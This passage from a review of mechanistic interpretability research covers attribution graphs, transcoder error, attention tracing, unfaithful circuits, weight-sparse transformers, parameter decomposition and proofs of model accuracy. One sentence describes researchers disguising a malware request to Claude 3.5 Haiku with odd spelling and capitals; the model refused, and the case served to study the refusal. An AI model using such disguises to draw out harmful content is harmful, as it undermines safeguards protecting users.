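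This completeness score is unrelated to component completeness, which concerns parts missing from a circuit. Neither score shows whether the features alone would give the right answer. In the example, the error node lowers the answer's logit by 2, but it would count the same if it raised the logit by 2.

### How much remains as error

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the two scores by running the 18-layer model on a prompt whose next word is "telephone". The cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61, against 0.37 for separate transcoders in each layer. Their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78. These scores come from a single prompt, but they fit the arithmetic above,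 because errors compound less over shorter paths.

Open models gave similar results in 2026. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reached replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 20% to 30% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained. In November, Zhuo and colleagues reported a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 for Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged over 100 prompts, with 27% of the variance unexplained. The unexplained share was highest in the middle layers. It was over 40% in layers 15 to 19 when every layer had the same number of active features, and letting the number vary between layers lowered it by less than two percentage points.

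Unexplained variance falls slowly as transcoders get larger. In the same experiments, doubling the number of features cut it by about 11%. At that rate, halving it would take about 76 times as many features, but the trend was measured over only a fourfold range of sizes.

A replacement model's output can get closer to the original model's while its replacement score gets worse. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint review by several laboratories, describes an example with GPT-2. Further training of the replacement model reduced the KL divergence between the two models' outputs from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

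An average score can also hide a graph that fails at the crucial point. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware, disguising the request with odd spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. Lindsey and colleagues also found that error nodes often block the important paths.

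### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is one of the clearest cases because researchers can plot a feature's response to every pair of two-digit numbers instead of guessing its meaning from examples. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has several parallel paths. In the path for the last digit, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths use the approximate sizes of the numbers, and one estimates a sum of around 92. The paths meet in features for sums ending in 95, and the model answers "95".

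The features for combinations of digits are necessary because a feature adds an input from the first number to an input from the second, then applies a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected sums of 5 directly, so that it was active for 1+4 and 2+3. The inputs for those two sums have the same total as the inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 both exceed the threshold, the inputs for 1+3 or 2+4 must too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The transcoder therefore needs an intermediate step, which works like a lookup table.

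Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features in Haiku itself to the negative of their normal values, with attention still frozen. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but had little effect on the paths for size, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for approximate size didn't affect the last-digit path. These results support the claim that the paths are separate, but not a precise rule for the wrong answers. Adding 9 to 9 might explain the 98, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that would come from adding 6 to 6.

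The graph shows that information about 36 and 59 reaches the equals sign, but not why the attention heads move it there. The simplified diagram also leaves out features such as "this is a math problem", which are necessary for the model's answer but which the researchers found uninteresting. They chose not to measure how much of the behavior such diagrams reproduce. The features were also hard to label correctly. Working from text examples alone, the team at first thought the feature for 6 plus 9 detected any sum ending in 5.

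### Explaining where the heads attend

Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so for some capabilities they leave out the main step. In the two-name task, GPT-2 small picks "Mary" by steering the attention of its name mover heads away from "John". An attribution graph could show the token "Mary" raising the logit of "Mary" without showing why the model didn't copy "John".

The same thing happened when Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model continued with "Sally", and the graph showed only that "Sally" had come from the earlier "Sally". They write that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

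Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to attention. Before softmax, a head's attention score is the product of a query vector, a fixed matrix and a key vector. They write the residual stream at each of the two positions as a sum of features, a constant and an error. The score then splits into one term for each pair:

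attention score = sum over all pairs of (query component × fixed matrix × key component)

The terms add up to the score, so researchers can rank the pairs and see which ones made the head attend. With 100 components at each position, there are 10,000 pairs.

The researchers also need to know which heads carry each edge. When two features are many layers apart, there are too many possible routes through the heads to list. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer and its attention part splits into one contribution per head. But this method no longer treats the MLPs as linear, so the influence of one feature on another through an MLP may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

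With this method, they found that the heads that copy "Sally" combine two searches, one for any name and one for the name of an aunt or uncle. When they reversed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the important heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and produced common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads take over when one stops attending.

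They also studied a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. Heads at the end of the prompt attended to B because of "correct answer" features there. When the researchers suppressed these features on B and added them to A or C, the model chose that option instead. The new method explained the attention but not how the model had recognized 1945 as correct, because error nodes, the other kind of remainder, hid the inputs from other words.

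A word's attention score also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to it. Softmax weighs each score against the others, so a head may attend to "Sally" because every other word scored lower. The method gives those other scores too, but researchers have to search them by hand for the ones that mattered. Kamath and colleagues also left open how the model uses word position, which would matter if the text named two aunts. Their evidence is a small set of case studies in one model, so it shows that the gap can be narrowed, but not how much of the model's attention the features explain.

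### When the replacement takes a shortcut

Even a graph with no error nodes could describe the wrong mechanism. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a tiny network in which this happens. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer compares a with b and c with d, and the second combines the results.

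The cross-layer transcoder they trained reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but had no active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly. In the real network, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer. A graph built from this transcoder would have a perfect replacement score, because it has no error, but would leave out a step the network depends on.

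Lange and colleagues argue that the training penalty favors features that jump from the input to the output. Activating a new feature in a later layer increases the penalty much more than letting an active feature write to more layers. The usual penalty grows with the square root of the number of layers a feature writes to, so writing equally to nine layers incurs only three times the penalty of writing to one.

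The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of Lange and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders for each layer showed no such imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model recites the MIT software license. The separate transcoders had features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on other texts, including an invented license. The cross-layer graph had no such features and made the recitation look like pure memorization. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the true mechanism in Gemma, so the cross-layer explanation could be the right one.

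Anthropic's researchers had raised the general problem themselves. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that a transcoder can't differ much from the model, because it has to match the real values after every layer. Two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm. But in the paper's counterexample, a transcoder trained to imitate a network that computes absolute values learned a special feature for one input that was common in its training data, although the network treats that input like any other. The example from Lange and colleagues weakens the argument further for cross-layer transcoders, because their transcoder matched both layers but still skipped a step.

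The other reply is to test graphs by intervening in the original model. Over 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the model. But their method nearly guarantees that a direct edge will pass this test, so the informative tests are those of longer chains, where a missing intermediate step would matter most. When they disturbed the model and its local replacement in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged substantially over further layers.

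Olah proposed a remedy that also provides a measurement, which is to train the transcoder to match the network's Jacobian as well as its outputs. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. This training removed the false feature in the absolute-value example.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured how closely the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs match in open models, using a separate transcoder for each layer. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely matched a single neuron, and the other features alone reached only about 0.05. Olah had cautioned against expecting a perfect match, because neurons that each take part in several features blur the MLP's Jacobian, but 0.3 is still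 low for a component meant to replace the MLP.

They also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small correction to their combined output. This method reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but the resulting predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to have little effect on the model's answers. However, transcoders were much better at picking out specific two-word phrases.

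### From one prompt to a capability

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but not how it adds numbers in general. Graphs for the same capability can differ quite a lot. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

Lindsey and colleagues report another example, in which the company Goodfire traced GPT-2's answer to the greater-than prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". One feature was active only for start years ending in a number close to 11, and it suppressed smaller numbers and promoted larger ones. Another promoted even numbers after an odd start year, which doesn't help the model choose a later year. A graph for 1732 might contain different features, so neither graph alone would show whether the model has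 a general rule.

Ameisen and colleagues came closest to a general account when they studied addition. They computed the direct weights between features, which are the same on every prompt. These weights are hard to interpret across all features because many strong connections link features that are never active together, so they kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 received input from features for 6 plus 9 and for 7 plus 8. But the weights cover only direct paths through the residual stream and leave out paths through attention heads.

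The features may also split a simpler method into separate pieces. Lindsey and colleagues point to separate research suggesting that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables instead. Even if the model adds by rotating these representations, a large enough set of lookup tables could match its results on every sum tested without showing the rotation.

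To explain addition as a capability, researchers would have to state which features become active for any two numbers and how they combine, then test this rule on sums they didn't use to find it. The explanation would also have to work without running the original model. At present, a graph's error nodes and attention patterns come from running the model on the prompt being explained, so the graph cannot predict the answer to a new prompt. Researchers would then have to confirm the intermediate steps by intervening in the original model, because a lookup table can give the right sums without following the same steps.

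For other capabilities, the rule would also have to cover features that stay inactive. In Haiku, a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses "can't answer" features. Ordinary graphs show only active features, so a graph of a correct answer about Jordan omits these features. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", so they had to look beyond the prompt they wanted to explain.

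## Models trained so that their circuits are simple

All the explanations of language models so far started with a trained model and tried to untangle it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models so that their circuits would be simple. One of these circuits, which closes quotations in Python code, is the closest thing to a completely mapped mechanism in a language model.

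### Training with almost every weight at zero

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one of the numbers in the vector at each position). Such models often spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for many concepts. Gao and colleagues discouraged this by limiting how many weights could be nonzero, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, and spreading a concept over many channels uses up the limited number of nonzero weights.

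The researchers trained the models as usual, except that after every update they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each node to be nonzero. The one exception to this sparsity was a full table of how likely each token is to follow any given token, which they included so that the sparse weights wouldn't have to store this information. The training data was Python code written by other language models.

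Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, and follow its name with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% on the right answer. A node in these circuits can be a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight. During the search, they mean-ablated every node outside the circuit, setting each to its average over the pretraining data.

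At the same target loss of 0.15, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the sparse model also badly damaged the model's performance on the task. But the loss measures whether the circuit gets the right answers, not whether it matches the model, so a circuit could reach the target by a method the model doesn't use.

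### The quote-closing circuit, step by step

A Python string that opens with a single quote must close with a single quote, and the same goes for double quotes. In the test prompts, the opening quote comes right after a parenthesis, as in print('hello'), and the two characters form one token. The circuit works as follows:

1. The opening token writes to the residual stream, using different channels for single and double quotes.
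2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read those channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for either kind of quote. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer uses the detector as its key. Its query is a nearly constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the words in between.
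4. The head uses the classifier as its value and copies it to the final position. A positive value raises the score of the closing double quote, and a negative value raises that of the single quote.

The quote circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and Gao and colleagues say their diagram includes everything the model needs to do the task almost perfectly. A reader can follow the calculation one weight at a time. The circuit for indirect objects is much less detailed, because its smallest parts are attention heads with nearly 200,000 weights each.

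The researchers checked their descriptions of the nodes with activation patching. To test the claim that the query is constant, they also fixed it at one value across all the pretraining data. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output. The description is therefore a good approximation, but on code in general, about 18% of the head's benefit depends on variation that the description ignores.

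### The bracket circuit and the mistakes it predicted

A second task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the model does this by averaging:

1. Each opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which act as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 combines these channels into one value. Its query is close to zero, so it attends about equally to every token, and its output is the average of the detector over the text so far. The model uses this average as its measure of depth.
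3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. It also has an attention sink, a learned constant that competes with the tokens for attention. The head is active only if the depth is high enough to outweigh the sink, and it then raises the score of the double bracket.

An average is an unreliable way to count. In an invented example, suppose the detector is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. After ten tokens, the average is 0.1 for a flat list with one opening bracket and 0.2 for a nested list with two, so a cutoff of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list reaches 40 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.05, and the model will probably mistake it for a flat list.

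Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the intact model, which did wrongly choose the single bracket on long nested lists. Its errors followed the decline in the depth channel. They also predicted the opposite mistake. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets.

These results are stronger evidence than a low task loss. The search tries many sets of nodes and keeps one that scores well, so the low loss is partly a result of that selection, but the long lists played no part in choosing the circuit. A less detailed explanation, such as "the model counts brackets", would also have made the wrong prediction, since it gives no reason to expect trouble with long lists. And because the researchers tested the intact model, the failure can't be a side effect of ablation. However, the predictions mainly test the averaging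 step and provide little evidence about the rest of the circuit.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they may use an average too, but a different method could also get worse as lists get longer. Gao and colleagues did not trace the circuit in the dense models.

### The edges that the diagrams leave out

The quote circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses only 9. The other 32 connect these parts to the rest of the model, and the explanation doesn't cover what they do on other text. Only some of the nodes had the same meaning across all the pretraining data.

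The bracket circuit is much more entangled. Its six main channels have 283 edges, while the simplified diagram shows four. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two of the remaining signals to compensate. They argued that the omitted parts mostly amplify existing signals. When they replaced the outputs of those parts with simple linear functions, the loss on the pretraining data rose 18% and 22% as much as when they set the outputs to zero. The omitted parts are therefore mostly, but not entirely, redundant.

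The third circuit they studied by hand tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the name appears again, a second head uses the name to find that place and copies the type forward. The two heads' seven channels have 100 edges. The researchers describe this explanation as partial.

The researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. None meets the standard of causal scrubbing. In early tests, merely replacing the supposedly irrelevant nodes with their values on other text hurt performance much more than mean ablation did. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

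### When pruning finds a circuit that the model doesn't use

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense model, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several tests suggested that the pruning could produce a mechanism the original model did not use.

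In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsense task: after text such as "when rita went to the woods," it had to predict "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of predicting "she" or "he". The nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that serve other purposes.

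Some parts also behaved differently after pruning. When predicting the pronoun, one head attended strongly to the name in the intact model but equally to every word in the pruned circuit. It still gave the right answer because the search had kept only values that were large at names and small elsewhere.

The clearest failure came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person mentioned. Drori pruned the model using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can also succeed on these sentences by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss, but many of these found circuits that used this wrong rule. Those circuits failed when both people had the same gender, although the intact model was right on 81% of such sentences.

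Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. The experiments also used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but Drori suspects they were less faithful. With mean ablation, even the circuit for the pronoun task had about 100 nodes. The results therefore show that a small, readable circuit with a low loss can be wrong, though they don't show that OpenAI's quote circuit is wrong. The bracket circuit has better support because its predictions held in the intact model.

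### Explaining parts over all the data

Another way to avoid depending on one set of prompts is to study what a single weight does across all of a model's training data. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

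For a rule to pass on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover no more than 25%. The rule also could not apply to more than half of all positions. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed reliably across ten samples of text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
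|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable rule. Some of these weights may have a simple role that the rules could not express, because nearly all the rules depended only on a word and its neighbors, and none could describe a condition such as "inside an open quotation". The rules also describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. For example, the nine input weights of one neuron that detects numbers had separate rules, such as one for one-digit numbers and another for two-digit numbers, but the rules alone don't explain how the neuron combines its inputs.

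Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations instead of weights. Each MLP layer of their five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, but only eight can be active at a time. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. It kept 95% of that probability with only 11 neurons active, and 20% with those 11 removed. For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons was enough, with a median of 12. Each circuit explains a single prediction and covers only the MLP neurons.

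The model is also useful for testing other methods, because its neurons are a known answer to compare against. A transcoder trained on one MLP layer reproduced the layer's output with 1% error, but the vectors its features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with those of the real neurons (0.47 for a sparse autoencoder). So even when a layer consists of a few active units, a transcoder can reproduce its output almost exactly without recovering those units.

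### Whether a model built to be explained counts

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and the scattered zeros in a sparse model's weights prevent this. Gao and colleagues expect weight-sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, and they had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so the method is unlikely to produce a frontier model.

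The researchers also tried to connect sparse models to dense ones using bridges, which are pairs of maps that translate activations between the two models. They placed a bridge before each attention and MLP layer and trained the bridges together with the sparse model, so that a calculation could start in one model and finish in the other while still giving the dense model's predictions.

To test the bridges, the researchers gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's quote classifier to the value it has for a single quote, used the bridges to translate this change, and applied it to the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The first result suggests that the dense model also represents the type of quote at that point, but it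 doesn't show that the dense model computes or uses this information in the same way as the sparse one.

Whether the quote circuit explains the capability depends on which model's capability is meant. A sparse model that closes quotations correctly has the capability as much as any other model does. The researchers limited the number of weights but didn't program the circuit, which formed during training. If the circuit passed stricter tests, it would show that a language model can learn a capability that people can explain completely.

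A complete explanation of how a sparse model closes quotations would not show how GPT-2 small or any other dense model does it. On the two-name task, He and colleagues found that models with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can rely on different numbers of heads. Limiting the weights is a much bigger change than a different random starting point. It also discourages the backups and overlapping roles that make ordinary models hard to explain, so explaining a sparse model completely may avoid the main difficulty. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside worth accepting for clean circuits.

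Some evidence suggests that sparse and dense models are alike. Tokens that are hard for sparse models to predict tend to be hard for dense ones, and the correlation is about as strong as it is between two dense models trained from different random starting points. But models can behave similarly even when their mechanisms differ.

### Splitting up the weights of an ordinary model

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of a model that has already been trained in the normal way. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on ordinary text. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of pieces plus a small correction:

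matrix = sum over pieces of (write vector × read vector) + correction

Each piece measures how strongly its input matches one pattern, the read vector, and adds that much of another pattern, the write vector, to the output. Unlike a transcoder, this method keeps the model's own architecture, and it works for attention as well as MLPs. The model needed about 10,000 pieces, and an average of 205 of them mattered at each position in a text.

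A second network learns to predict which pieces matter for each token. If its predictions are right, removing any combination of the other pieces should leave the output unchanged. During training, an adversary therefore searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most. This prevents the method from treating two pieces as unimportant just because their effects cancel when both are removed.

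The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces but no correction, and 2.84 when the researchers randomly weakened the supposedly unimportant pieces. Keeping only the important pieces gave a loss between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that range after 8% to 12% of its training, so the discarded pieces account for much of what it learned later.

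The researchers then looked for the pieces behind single predictions. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a set of pieces that preserves this prediction, first without an adversary and then with one:

| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | Probability when an adversary chooses what else to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
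| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two readable paths. One uses attention in layer 3 to carry the information that a princess is female to the next word, and the other recognizes "lost" as a verb that a pronoun may follow. The six pieces also give the right answer for "The lady lost". By the usual test, they would look like an excellent explanation.

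The adversary shows that the six pieces are incomplete. They produce "her" when everything else is removed, but the model normally has other active paths that favor other words, and more pieces are needed to counteract those paths. The same thing happened when the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v", where the search kept 14 pieces without an adversary and 158 with one. Bushnaq and colleagues think that this problem affects much of the research on circuits. It could apply to OpenAI's quote circuit, since its test fixed all the other nodes at their averages at once and did not try other combinations.

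An adversary can also be too strict. With enough attempts, it may find a rare combination of removals that turns random noise in unused parts into a large error, even if the explanation is good. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strong an adversary an explanation should have to withstand. Their decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of search, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model, but the divergence was 40 after 320 steps.

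They did not fully interpret the larger sets of pieces, and they call their explanations incomplete. Their graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the rule for combining the pieces. Like the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, these graphs can't produce an answer without the original model.

Other researchers have applied the approach to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each piece of the weights to the features it reads or writes. It applies this method to Qwen-3-8B and also uses it to recover mechanisms behind the circuit for indirect objects. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, which gives an ordinary model some of the simple connections that OpenAI obtained through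 training. It tests this on models from GPT-2 small to Qwen3.5-27B, on tasks including indirect objects and greater-than.

At the same level of accuracy, their circuits usually needed fewer connections than circuits made from transcoder features, and the method used less than 1% as much data. But in most of these tests they replaced only one matrix. When they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, they had to retrain the remaining nonzero values because errors could build up. They also scored each circuit against the approximated model, so the score leaves out any difference between that model and the original.

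## Explanations judged by what can be deduced from them

The tests described so far all involve running the model, or part of it, on sample prompts. A stricter standard is to judge an explanation by the performance figure someone can derive from it without running samples. For example, GPT-2 small scores the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of two-name prompts, and a reader with a good enough explanation could work out roughly that figure from the weights. The clearest successes by this standard involve networks far smaller than any language model.

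### Proofs that a model is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned an explanation of a small transformer into proofs that the transformer is accurate. They trained 151 versions of a model with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Each version takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

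Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, almost regardless of its position or of the last number in the sequence. The head then copies whatever it attends to. For the sequence 40, 12, 7, 25, nearly all the attention goes to 40, so the model outputs 40.

Each proof combines a calculation that takes the model's weights and returns a number with an argument that, for any weights, this number can't exceed the model's true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 models. The table gives average results for some of the strategies, with the operation counts and the last column rounded to powers of two.

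| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic, with attention simplified | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 16.8 million possible sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works, but each extra number in the sequence would require 64 times as many runs.

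The cubic proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted average of what it attends to. To check 40, 12, 7, 25, the proof keeps the largest number and the last one, and fills the other places with copies of a single number, as in 40, 12, 12, 25 and 40, 7, 7, 25. If the model is right on all such simpler sequences, it must be right on the original. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million. The guaranteed accuracy falls to 95.3% because the proof counts any sequence that fails the check as an error, even if the model gets it right.

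The sub-cubic proofs consider parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each, which avoids going through every combination of three numbers. But one part may be at its worst when the largest number in a sequence is 10 and another when it is 50, and both can't be true of the same sequence. The trick in the last row of the table reduces this problem by first separating out whatever depends on the number both parts share.

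Unexplained dimensions are the free parameters still needed to describe the model's behavior fully, assuming the proof is right about the model's structure. A brute-force proof leaves one score unexplained for each of the 64 possible answers on every sequence. Gross and colleagues found that proofs with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. The steps they couldn't shorten seemed to involve parts of the model they didn't understand, such as how the weights carry out the copying.

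Shorter proofs also gave weaker guarantees, partly because the explanation was only approximately true. When proofs treated attention as depending on a single pattern, the guarantees were stronger for models where that pattern was more dominant. The proofs led to no new kind of insight about the model. Still, in *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four approaches to interpretability using criteria from the philosophy of science, and judged compact proofs promising because they address many of those criteria.

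### Why small errors ruin a proof

A proof has to hold whatever the unexplained parts of the model do. Gross and colleagues describe this as a kind of ablation in which the unexplained parts take the values that hurt performance most. Parameter decomposition also uses an adversary, but a proof has to cover every possible attack, not just those a search finds.

The trouble comes from structureless errors, which are small deviations from the explanation that follow no known pattern. Suppose an output contains 10,000 such errors, each +0.01 or −0.01 (the numbers are invented). If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and typically add up to about 1. Without a reason why they cancel, a proof must allow for a total of 100.

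This happened even in the one-layer model. A table of 64 by 64 numbers determines how much attention each number gets, and one pattern in it is about 600 times stronger than the next. The researchers could replace the table with this pattern and lose little. But the table is a product of four matrices, and a shorter proof would simplify each of them separately. When they tried this, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. With more layers, errors can combine in more ways. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation a person could follow of why random errors don't build up across layers.

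### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, concluded that guarantees for large neural networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that proof is too strict a requirement because it is hard to prove a lack of structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate.

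ARC's alternative is to assume that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and make a best guess from that. The guess can change if someone finds more structure. ARC applied this approach to the model that finds the largest of several numbers, approximating the errors instead of bounding them. The estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the bounds from the proofs were.

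ARC now calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the idea is that the estimate is deduced from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalizes from examples. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a network that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs checked. The sampling estimate of its average output is 1. A mechanistic estimator with no information about the network's structure and a default estimate of 0 should count those 100 outputs as 1 and all the rest as 0. It may estimate an average of 1 only when given a reason why the network always outputs 1.

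A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. For example, if a model has to choose among ten positions, 10% is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. ARC therefore uses two tests of an estimate's quality.

The simpler test compares the estimate's error with that of random sampling, given the same amount of computation. If a model is right 95.3% of the time, running it on 10,000 random inputs typically estimates that accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. To be competitive, a mechanistic estimate has to come as close with no more computation than those 10,000 runs. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the model, made by adding noise to its weights or by retraining it.

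ARC conjectures that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling if it is given a suitable explanation of the network that is no longer than roughly the network itself. The first version allowed the "explanation" to simply state the answer, so ARC required the same explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC expects many networks to contain structures too complicated for anyone to understand, so it wants explanations that an algorithm can use, whether or not they make sense to people. An explanation that meets this standard might not satisfy someone who wants to know, in words, how a model picks "Mary".

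### Counting surprise in bits

ARC's other test, surprise accounting, measures how surprising the model's behavior remains once someone has the explanation:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise left given the explanation

The unit is the bit. If an explanation relies on a fact that had a one-in-two chance of being true, that counts as one bit. A one-in-1,024 coincidence counts as ten bits.

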